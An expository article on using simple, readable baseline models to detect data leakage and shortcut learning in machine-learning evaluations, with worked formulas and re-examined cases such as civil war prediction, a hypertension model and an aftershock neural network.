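# Transparent baselines as a tool for detecting leakage and shortcut learning

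## What are leakage, shortcuts and transparent baselines?

A transparent baseline is a simple predictive model whose whole decision rule a person can read. It may be a formula with a handful of weights, a short list of yes-or-no questions or a count of certain words. Researchers run it on the same task as a more complex model and compare the scores. The complex model is usually a black box, which means nobody can read its rule directly. Examples include large neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees.

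The comparison checks the test itself. A high score on unseen data is normally evidence that a model has learned something useful, but a flaw in the data can produce the same score. A gap alarm occurs when a black box beats a well-tuned transparent baseline by more than is plausible for the task. A level alarm occurs when a baseline scores above chance without the information that the task should require. Researchers often look for level alarms with a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each item, such as the answer options of a multiple-choice question without the question.

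### Training, testing and scoring

A predictive model learns from examples, each with inputs, called features, and a correct answer, called the label. A hospital model might use age, weight and blood results as features, and whether the patient developed high blood pressure within a year as the label. Developers fit the model on a training set and measure its performance on a separate test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes a third set, the validation set, which developers use for choices such as when to stop training. Once developers use a score to make such a choice, the data behind that score no longer count as test data.

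Developers often use cross-validation when a dataset is small. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been the test set once. Averaging the results makes the estimate less dependent on one lucky or unlucky split, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when related records appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset holds 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people. A random split leaves segments from the same person on both sides, and a model can then score well by recognising the person. A grouped split avoids this by keeping all of each person's segments on the same side.

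Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much independent evidence such data contain:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of records, m is the average number of records per person, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same person. With 600 records, 20 per person and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48.

The usual score for yes-or-no predictions is the AUC (area under the curve). It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A difference of 0.01 is one AUC point. AUC is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed hospital records in which 2.0% of admissions ended in death. A rule that always predicts survival would be right 98%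 of the time on these records, but its AUC would be 0.5.

### What makes a model transparent

Logistic regression is the standard transparent baseline for data in tables. It turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Each weight b gives the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. The odds ratio, e^b, is the factor by which a one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the odds of the outcome. Ramadan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital from diagnosis codes, and the odds ratio for the code "brain death" was about 113. A doctor can see from that result, without further statistics, that something is wrong with the forecast.

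Short decision trees, word-count classifiers and fixed rules are also transparent baselines. A short decision tree is a sequence of questions ("Is the patient over 60?", "Is the blood pressure above 140?") that ends in a prediction. A word-count classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text, ignoring their order. A fixed rule, such as "always pick the longest answer", involves no training.

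Whether a model is transparent depends as much on its size as on its type. A decision tree that grows without limit can end up with a branch for nearly every training record, so that it memorizes the data and is too large to read in practice. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, added duplicates of evaluation records to the training data of six kinds of model. Unrestricted decision trees gained the most from the duplicates. Naive Bayes, which weighs each feature separately, gained the least, followed by logistic regression. Among decision trees, therefore, only short ones count as transparent baselines here. A logistic regression with thousands of weights can be read one line at a time at best.

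### Three families of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship is absent from the population the scientific claim is about, so the test score is usually too high. They sort the cases they found into three families.

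One family of leakage occurs when training and test data are not cleanly separated. Duplicate records are the clearest example. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied 20% of the test records, including their labels, into the training set for each of eight datasets. Average AUC rose by 2.55 points for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and 0.65 points for logistic regression.

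Test data can also leak into training when no record appears in both sets. Given 10,000 columns of random numbers and 60 random labels, some columns will match the labels by chance. A researcher who picks the best columns on the full dataset before splitting it has already used the test labels. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, this mistake produced an accuracy of 93.3%. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about chance level, when the columns were selected using only the training data. Simple models are vulnerable too. In Sharma's benchmark, the same error inflated the score of logistic regression by about 2.5 points and that of the random forest by only 0.74.

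Another kind of leakage comes from illegitimate features. In 2018 Chengyin Ye and colleagues published a model that used electronic health records to predict who would develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within the next year. It reached an AUC of 0.870 on data from the following year. According to the study's abstract, reprinted as a teaching exercise in UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, the model was already in use in Maine. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) noted in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that five of the model's six top-ranked inputs were common drugs for high blood pressure, including lisinopril and losartan. A patient who takes such a drug very likely has the condition already, even if the diagnosis is missing from the record, so the model may have been finding existing patients with incomplete records.

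It is unknown how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs, and Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked the original team for a corrected figure. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, a later study by Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues (2026), gives a rough idea of what is possible without that clue. The researchers first removed 2,502 men whose survey answers or prescription records pointed to existing hypertension. All four of their models, including logistic regression, then reached about 0.77. The gap between 0.870 and 0.77 does not measure the effect of the leak, because the later study used a different population and forecast over ten years instead of one.

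The remaining family concerns test sets that do not come from the population of interest. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the test was easier than diagnosis in the clinic. They also include in this family having the same patient in both the training and test sets, if the claim is about new patients. Training on later data and testing on earlier data belongs here too when the aim is to forecast.

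### Proxy features and shortcuts

The blood-pressure drugs are a proxy feature, meaning an input that stands in for the answer. Diagnosis codes were another in the study by Ramadan and colleagues. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict death during the stay relies on information that would not yet be available. Logistic regression on the codes alone reached an AUC of 0.976, slightly higher than two tree ensembles. This kind of leakage is the easiest to spot because the proxy is a named column that someone can question.

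Shortcuts are a broader problem than leakage. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a small neural network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well. When position no longer matched shape, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

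In that experiment, no training picture leaked into the test set, and no column contained the answer. But because the split was random, the training and test sets had the same regularities, so rules based on position, the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) or shape could all pass. Distinguishing between these rules requires a test set with different regularities.

Leakage is a fault in the data or the test, while a shortcut is a rule that a model has learned. The two overlap when the rule relies on the fault, as with "takes lisinopril, so will have hypertension". A shortcut can also occur without leakage. Photographs of cows mostly show grass, so an image classifier can do well by detecting grass, then fail on a cow on a beach. The link between cows and grass is real and not the result of a processing error, but detecting grass is not the ability that the test was supposed to measure.

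Leakage and shortcuts overlap more than these examples suggest. Geirhos and colleagues give a pneumonia classifier as an example of a shortcut. It had learned to recognise the hospital from marks on the X-ray, such as a metal token, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan classify pneumonia models that fail on another hospital's images as cases of leakage through sampling bias. Both descriptions fit. If the claim is about hospitals in general and the test covers only a few, the test set comes from the wrong population and the model has also learned a shortcut.

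### Real signal depends on the use

Real signal, by contrast, is a link between inputs and labels that also holds where the model is meant to be used. Whether a feature provides real signal therefore depends on the intended use. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review from October 2026, illustrates this with laboratory values that are part of the definition of kidney disease. A model can properly use these values to identify patients who have the disease now, but high scores based on them are not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

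In a 2008 data-mining competition to detect breast cancer from mammography data, patients' identification numbers turned out to predict the disease. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, report that 36% of patients with a number below 20,000 had cancer, against 1% of those between 100,000 and 500,000. The pattern also held in the test data, so the test score did not reveal the problem. They suspected that the organisers had merged data from different institutions; the organisers later said that they had combined examples from different periods to increase the number of cancer cases. Whether the number was legitimate to use depends on how the groups arose. It was a leak if patients were placed in a group because they had cancer. If the groups were regions with different cancer rates, and doctors would use the model across those regions, the information would be fair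 to use, though Rosset and colleagues thought a more direct measure of the underlying cause would be better.

Whether a feature leaks the label often depends on when it was generated. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, a 2024 paper, warns that any information generated after the intended moment of use can leak the label. In a model that predicts sepsis, for example, an order for antibiotics may reveal that a doctor has already diagnosed it. The same order would be harmless in a model that predicts how treated patients fare a week later.

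### Where the two alarms come from

Both alarms predate the names used here. Rosset and colleagues advised modellers to decide beforehand what a reasonable model should achieve, and to investigate results far above or below that. When modellers have no such expectation, they recommended comparing several models and investigating large differences.

Their example came from another 2008 competition, on predicting pneumonia from hospital files. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes, which left some pneumonia patients with no diagnosis codes. A logistic regression that treated the number of codes as a quantity scored an AUC of 0.80. When the team gave each count its own weight, the AUC rose to 0.88, because the model could then single out patients with no codes. The team wrote that such a large gain from so small a change should have raised concern. This is in effect a gap alarm, with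 both models readable.

Shachar Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues turned this experience into a general theory, first at a conference in 2011 and then in *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They defined leakage as introducing information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. As Roth notes, their scheme separates illegitimate features from illegitimate training examples, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan ask where in the work the error enters. Instructors now teach students to suspect results that look too good. LeDataSciFi's course text *Data Leakage Defined* tells them to establish a baseline and apply a "smell test".

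Geirhos and colleagues gave the clearest early statement of the level alarm in a 2020 paper that grouped older ideas, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture), under the name "shortcut learning". They recommended checking whether a baseline exceeds expectations without using the intended features. One example is a model that answers questions about a film it has never been shown. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan applied the comparison with simple models to published research, most fully in a re-examination of civil war prediction.

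Either kind of alarm is a reason to inspect the data. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can establish the presence of leakage, because leakage depends on how each input arises in relation to the outcome. In the hypertension study, the decisive step was reading a list of drug names and knowing what doctors prescribe them for.

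## What can a comparison with a simple model show?

A gap alarm depends on the difference between two scores on the same test:

G = score(black box) − score(baseline)

A positive G has four possible sources. The data may contain real structure that the baseline cannot express. For example, if a drug helps younger patients and harms older ones, a logistic regression that gives the drug a single weight will miss the pattern, while a decision-tree ensemble can find it. The data may also contain leakage or a shortcut that only the black box can use. The researchers may have fitted the baseline badly. Or G may be positive by chance, because any finite test set slightly favours one model.

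G alone is not enough to separate these four unknown contributions, because it is a single number. A gap of six points could come entirely from structure, entirely from leakage, or from a mixture of poor tuning and luck. Leakage can also shrink G. In Sharma's benchmark, selecting features before the split helped logistic regression more than the random forest, so a real advantage for the forest would have looked smaller.

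Researchers can reduce two of the four sources without knowing anything about leakage. They can rule out a badly fitted baseline by tuning it properly. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) call a baseline strong if people can read it directly, its developers have optimised it for the task, and the evaluation uses suitable metrics. In one of their re-analyses, of COVID-19 deaths, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to the rare outcome reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.7 for the published neural network.

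Sampling error is a matter of counting. Suppose that on n test records only the black box is right on b of them, and only the baseline is right on c. If the score is accuracy, then G and its standard error are:

G = (b − c) / n

SE ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 500, b = 60 and c = 30, the gap is 6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10. With 100 records in the same proportions, the interval runs from about −2 to 14, so the gap could easily be zero. Wolfrath and colleagues also rebuilt a neural network for diagnosing heart disease, which scored 90% against 87% for logistic regression. The dataset had 303 patients and the original study tested on a tenth of them, about 30, so a difference of three points is one patient.

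To separate real structure from leakage, researchers have to remove the suspected leak from the data and score both models again. Better tuning or more data of the same kind will not separate them, because real structure and leakage are both genuine patterns in the data.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 records, and 200 of them are copies of training records. A model that memorises its training data gets all 200 copies right and 70% of the other 800, so its overall accuracy is (200 + 560) / 1,000 = 76%. Logistic regression has too few weights to store individual records, so it scores 70% on both groups, which puts it 6 points behind overall. Once the researchers delete the copies, both models score 70%.

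If d is the share of duplicates and a is the accuracy on clean records, duplicates create a gap of d(1 − a), which here is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If both models were 95% accurate on clean records, the same share of duplicates would add only one point. A small gap on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean. Sharma's results follow the same pattern. Averaged over three kinds of model, duplicates added the most on the two datasets with the lowest clean AUCs (3.57 points at an AUC of 0.70, and 4.82 at 0.74).

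Now suppose the clean dataset gains a column that staff filled in after the outcome was known. Both models can use it, and both jump to 95%. G is zero, so the gap alarm does not go off, however large the leak is. A level alarm still works, because a model given only the new column also scores about 95%, although that column should not be enough to make the prediction.

In Ramadan and colleagues' study of diagnosis codes, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the two tree ensembles, so the gap between simple and complex models gave no warning. The warning sign was that their models outperformed published ones that used the same hospital's records and many more inputs, even though the researchers had deliberately withheld vital signs, laboratory values and medications.

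Sometimes a model's score is so high that it suggests a problem even without a baseline. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, describes early models with an AUC of exactly 1.00 in every round of cross-validation. The researchers treated this as a warning sign and found two columns recorded after the outcome, current enrolment status and a graduation flag. Without them, the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 1.00 to about 0.94.

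Leaks can also raise every model's score by a similar amount without making any model perfect. In target encoding, developers replace a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the records in it. Sharma did this with a random category unrelated to the outcome and included the test labels in the averages. All three kinds of model gained between 2.09 and 2.60 points, so the gap between any two moved by about half a point at most. Small categories leaked more because each test record's own label made up more of the average. Logistic regression gained 5.87 points with about two records per category and 0.61 with fifty.

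### Matching the baseline to the leak

A baseline's score can signal a leak only if the baseline lacks the information the task should require and we know what score to expect from it. Which baseline to use depends on the kind of leak.

| Kind of leak | Baseline that would catch it | What the baseline receives | Expected result on a sound test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy feature | Single-feature model | One column at a time | No better than experts would expect from that column |
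| Duplicates | Nearest neighbour | The most similar training records and their labels | Little change when near-copies are removed |
| Source cues | Metadata-only model | Hospital, scanner or date, without the image or text | Chance, or the known differences in risk between sources |
| Answer style | Partial-input baseline | For example, the answer options without the question | Chance |
| Time shift | Date rule | Dates that appear in the item | Chance |

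For proxy features, *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) gives a simple score. For each value v of a feature f, a lookup rule predicts the most common label among the records with that value. The share of records it gets right is

L(f) = Σᵥ (nᵥ / N) · max_c p(y = c | f = v)

where nᵥ is the number of records with value v, N is the total, and the last term is the share of the most common label c among those records. Because L is high whenever one label dominates, the paper rescales it using the majority label's share, p_maj:

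L* = (L − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 network records are normal and 100 are attacks. One sensor produced 100 of the records, including 95 of the attacks, and the other 900 records include the remaining 5. The lookup rule is right on 990 records, so L is 0.99 and L* is 0.90. A sensor's identity should not be that informative about attacks in general. However, the score is misleading if every record has its own value, as with a row number, because the rule is then right every time by construction. Calculating the score on held-out records avoids this.

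A high single-feature score is a reason to check when the column was filled in. In *PaMIR*, a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) warn that many such datasets include recovery amounts, written-off principal or days overdue. Lenders record these values after a borrower has run into trouble, so the values aren't available when lenders decide on a loan.

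A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar training records and copies or averages their labels. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) used one to predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. Averaging the labels of the five most similar training examples gave a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published neural networks. The team found that 49% of the test examples had a close match in the training data. After they removed these matches and reduced repetition within the training set, the correlation fell to 0.653. It did not fall to zero because similar molecules do tend to bind similarly, so with this baseline the drop in correlation is more informative about leakage than the correlation itself.

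Copying can also work for text. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) reports that about 30% of test questions overlapped with training questions. An untrained word-matching search answered about 20% of the test questions correctly by returning the answer to the most similar training question.

A date rule is the simplest baseline in the table. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined tests of membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. In one benchmark, WikiMIA, the texts presumed to be in the training data came from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and the others from pages on events after the start of 2023. The rule labelled a text as training data if every date in it was earlier than 2023. It caught 52.3%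 of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. At that error rate, guessing would catch 5%, and the best published method, which unlike the rule had access to the model, caught 43.2%.

A baseline that scores near chance rules out little beyond the cue it was built to detect. *Leak It* (2026) applied a date rule to a different benchmark, MIMIR, which has no time shift between the two groups, and the AUC was close to chance at 0.556. A word-count classifier on the same texts still reached 0.646, also without access to the model. For this reason, software can run several checks together. *bioLeak* (2026), a package for biomedical data, scans for proxy features, checks for batch associations (a batch is a group of samples processed together) and searches for duplicates.

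### Whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it

A level alarm shows that a cue is present in the data, but not that the black box relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, defining a spurious correlation as a link between the label and an input irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut as a spurious correlation that a model bases its decisions on.

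A model that works on images or text can use a cue only if the cue can also be recovered from the input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) separately measure an attribute's utility, meaning its link to the label, and its detectability, meaning how easily it can be inferred from the input. In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year of collection and the original image size scored highest on both, probably because they reflect the camera or the clinic. Age had some utility (0.035, against 0.052 for the year) but very low detectability (0.112, against 0.862 for the year), so an image model would have trouble using it as a shortcut. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility.

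In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested whether a cue existed, whether it was visible in the image, and whether the model depended on it. A model given no X-rays, only facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. The neural network given the X-rays reached 0.78. Another network could identify the scanner model from the image almost perfectly. The researchers then built a test set in which patients with and without fractures were similar in both personal details and hospital handling. On this set, the fracture network's AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

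They repeated the last step on a fracture model from another group, which scored 0.99 on both a random sample and matched patients. That dataset had fewer variables for matching, so the check was less complete. Still, both models may have had similar cues available, and only one is known to have depended on them.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to put these comparisons on one scale. Classical information theory measures how much an input X reveals about a label Y to someone with unlimited computing power. By that measure an encrypted message is as informative as the original, since it could in principle be decrypted. Xu and colleagues instead measure what a particular family of models, V, can extract:

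I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V might be all logistic regressions on a given set of features, or all neural networks of a certain design. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the best model in V gets no input and can only learn how common each label is. H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains when the best model in V gets X. Both are averages of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so the unit is bits. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the average, while a confident wrong one adds a lot.

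If the two labels in the worked example are equally common, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A model that always predicts with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has 0.88 bits of uncertainty left, so it has extracted 0.12 bits. When the leaked column raises both accuracy and confidence to 95%, the model extracts 0.71 bits.

If X and Y are independent, I_V is zero for every family, so the level alarm can be defined precisely as usable information in an input that should be irrelevant. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a pass-or-fail test with a tolerance of 0.01 bits, because estimates fluctuate around zero. The paper applies the idea to SHP, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of Reddit responses. The difference in length between two responses carried 0.066 bits about which one people preferred, compared with 0.117 for the full text. Word rarity carried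 0.006 bits, which is within the tolerance. The tolerance is fairly lenient, since a rule that is right about 56% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question carries roughly 0.01 bits.

Results for a partial-input baseline can be much larger. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) examined SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT, a neural language model, extracted between 1.06 and 1.31 bits from the full pairs, depending on the label. It still extracted between 0.55 and 0.59 bits from the second sentence alone, although the task is about the relation between the two, and almost nothing from the first alone. BERT is not transparent, but the same calculation works for a word-count classifier.

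### Why a baseline's score is a lower bound

Suppose a larger family U contains every model in V. The best model in U is then at least as good as the best in V, so H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X). If both families can also match the overall label frequencies, then H_U(Y) = H_V(Y), and subtracting gives

I_U(X→Y) ≥ I_V(X→Y)

The fitted baseline is only one member of V, and the best member may do better. Apart from sampling error, its score on held-out data is therefore a lower bound on what a more powerful model could extract. If a word-count classifier gets 0.3 bits from the answer options alone, a larger model that can represent the same classifier can get at least 0.3 bits without reading the question. But a score near chance does not rule out a cue that the baseline is too simple to find.

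Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from the same inequality that there is no need to evaluate simpler models when estimating a dataset's difficulty, because the task is always at least as easy for the larger model family. That is reasonable for measuring difficulty, but a readable model given a restricted input shows where the information comes from, which a total in bits does not.

The bound also holds only if the larger model has access to the baseline's input. Badgeley and colleagues' hospital variables gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the X-ray network, because pixels reveal the scanner but may not reveal everything else about how the hospital handled the case. A metadata-only score is therefore a lower bound for models that receive the metadata, but for an image model it shows a risk whose size depends on how well the metadata can be detected from the image.

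Estimates from finite data can be wrong in either direction. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error that are tighter for simpler model families and larger samples, so usable information is easier to estimate reliably for simple baselines. For a linear model with bounded inputs and weights, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The same framework exposes a limitation of G. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that subtracting a baseline's score gives the difference between two amounts of information. This difference does not measure what the more complex model adds, because the two models may capture different information. For example, a black box could tie with a baseline while being right about different cases. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one model on the baseline's inputs alone and another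 on those inputs plus the representation under study, then compare the two. For a black box, a simple version is to add its prediction to the logistic regression as an extra feature.

Badgeley and colleagues found that a model using only hospital variables had an AUC of 0.89. Adding the X-ray did not improve it, so the image contributed nothing measurable beyond those variables. When the simple model also used patient details, adding the X-ray raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91.

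## What was found when large advantages over simple models were re-examined?

In several published cases, researchers re-examined the data behind a striking result and worked out what had produced it. The most detailed of these cases concerns the prediction of civil war.

### Civil war prediction

Political scientists who study civil war usually work with one record per country per year. The features include the country's wealth, its terrain and whether it is a democracy, and the label usually indicates whether a civil war began. Such onsets are rare, with 115 in the 7,140 country-years (1.6%) of a widely used dataset that Hegre and Sambanis released in 2006. Logistic regression was the standard tool, and researchers used it mainly to explain past wars. From 2016, several papers reported that random forests and boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree concentrates on the records that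 earlier trees got wrong) predicted civil war much better than logistic regression.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers from January 2016 to May 2021 and found 124. Twelve of them predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. They checked the text and code of all twelve and found leakage in four. Those four, all published in leading journals, were the only ones of the twelve that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

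The study's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the scores before and after correction. The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression in each paper.

| Paper | Measure | As published (complex / logistic) | Corrected (complex / logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | AUC | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
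| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | AUC | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | AUC | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 | Accuracy | 0.990 / 0.987 | 0.974 / 0.972 |

The error in the 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues came from imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. Their test set had 896 records, including 19 war onsets. More than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The team imputed the training and test records together, with a method that also used the outcome. Most values in the test set were therefore estimates based partly on whether a war had begun, which is what the models were meant to predict.

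Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect with a simulation. They drew one variable, labelled GDP, from one bell curve for war and another for peace, with centres one standard deviation apart. Even the best possible rule would be expected to classify only about 69% of such records correctly. They then deleted some of the values and imputed them as the 2016 team had. The more values they deleted, the higher a random forest scored on the test set, although deleting data cannot make a real prediction task easier.

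The leak also helped the simple models. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the 2016 team's revised code, the forest scored 0.95 and the best logistic regression 0.83. With the imputation corrected, that logistic regression fell to 0.57. The forest had gained more because of how the imputed values were distributed. In the original records, agricultural exports as a share of GDP overlapped heavily between war and peace. The imputed values for the two groups did not overlap, and those for peace were concentrated in a narrow range. A decision tree can isolate such a range with two thresholds, one at each end. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so its prediction can only rise or only fall as the feature increases.

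The corrected scores for this paper are weak evidence. Nineteen onsets are too few to distinguish 0.64 from 0.68, and Kapoor and Narayanan caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is undesirable even when the imputation is done properly. The correction removes the evidence that the forest was better but doesn't show that it was worse.

### How the error spread

Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood, and later Yu Wang, trained and tested their models on the imputed version of the Hegre and Sambanis data that Muchlinski's team had released. Originally, 17.4% of the values had been missing, including about half of those for agricultural exports. Kapoor and Narayanan used the original data and imputed the training and test parts separately. The logistic regression in Colaresi and Mahmood's comparison rose from 0.77 to 0.79, while both random forests lost 16 points.

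The complex models' advantage in Wang's paper fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on re-examination. Even 0.01 may overstate it, because Wang's cross-validation mixed earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, the best logistic regression scored 0.80 and the best complex model 0.77.

Wang checked the 2016 paper and found mistakes in it, but his own comparison inherited the leak. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, who wrote the 2016 paper, replied to Wang and to two other critics, Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg, in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018). They admitted that two figures were wrong and that they had posted the wrong code and data for their out-of-sample test, part of which they had since lost. They stood by their findings and cited Colaresi and Mahmood as further support. This was a similar mistake to Wang's,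 because Colaresi and Mahmood's work relied on the same imputed data and so was not independent support.

The reply predates Kapoor and Narayanan's work and does not address the imputation error, which was in both the original and the revised code. It does make the fair point that scoring by accuracy would hide any advantage a better model had, because onsets are so rare. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Aaron Kaufman for responding to drafts of their paper.

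### Proxies for war

Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen wrote a paper mainly about forecasting Supreme Court decisions, with civil war as a further test. Several of their civil war features were proxies for the outcome. Some counted the civil wars in progress according to other researchers' datasets. Another gave the estimated duration of the war, which was blank if no war had begun.

Both kinds of model could use these columns, so boosted trees led logistic regression by only 0.3 percentage points. An alarm based on the gap between the models would not have gone off. One based on the level of performance probably would have, since a count of ongoing wars from another dataset should nearly match the label on its own.

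The paper's baseline always predicted peace and was right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan replaced it with a rule that predicts whatever happened in the same country the year before, which was right 97.5% of the time. The rule is so accurate because the task was to predict whether a war was ongoing, not whether one was starting, and wars often last for years. The published accuracy of 99.0% was only 1.5 points higher than the rule's, and that advantage disappeared when the proxies were removed. None of the corrected models beat the rule.

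### What the civil war cases say about the gap alarm

In this small literature, all four papers with leakage claimed an advantage over logistic regression, and no other paper did. This is weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because three of the papers used data imputed by the same team. There were therefore only two separate faults, one of which produced almost no gap. The 14-point gaps in two papers were still a good reason to investigate, because the forests used much the same information about countries as the older models.

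Kapoor and Narayanan found the faults by reviewing code, and they reviewed papers with and without large gaps in the same way. They write on the project's web page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that nobody could have caught any of the errors by reading the papers. Comparing scores could have helped a reader decide which code to inspect first, but not identify what was wrong with it.

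In one of the eight papers without leakage, chance could explain the model's advantage. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis reported in 2020 that a model built on theories of how conflicts escalate beat several alternatives, with an AUC of 0.85. Their test set contained 11 conflict onsets, and the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Kapoor and Narayanan compared the model with four others and found no significant difference from any of them. Nine of the twelve papers reported neither significance tests nor any measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

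### Earthquake aftershocks

A gap can also be large because the baseline was a poor choice. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues described in *Nature* a neural network that predicted where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. They divided the surrounding region into cells, and the network used 12 numbers derived from the estimated stress change in each cell to predict whether it had any aftershocks. The network reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress change, a traditional measure of how far an earthquake pushes nearby faults towards slipping.

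Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the network, which has 13,451 adjustable parameters. They then fitted a logistic regression with two, a constant and one weight. Its only input was the logarithm of the sum of the absolute stress components. It also scored 0.85. A second logistic regression did without stress, which researchers must calculate from uncertain assumptions about the ground, and used two more directly measurable quantities:

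Pr(aftershocks) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

Here r is the distance in metres from the cell to the part of the fault that broke, and d is the average slip along the fault, also in metres. With a slip of one metre, the formula gives a probability of 0.71 at 10 km and 0.19 at 100 km. These probabilities are far too high to take literally, because the training data was balanced between cells with and without aftershocks. Of the test cells that the model rated at 0.5 or more, only 5.4% had aftershocks, the same percentage as for the network. But the model ranked the cells slightly better than the network did, with an AUC of 0.86.

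The 27-point gap would have set off a gap alarm, and the first check, a better baseline, would have explained the gap without a leak. The score of 0.85 held up when re-examined, and only the claim that deep learning had improved on simpler methods failed.

The information for a better baseline was already available. Mignan and Broccardo point out that members of the same team had obtained about 0.85 from single stress measures in 2017. The 2018 abstract, reprinted in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Deep learning of aftershock patterns*, reports that each of three such measures explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. DeVries and colleagues presented this as a physical insight gained from the network, but it also meant that any one of the three measures could nearly replace the network.

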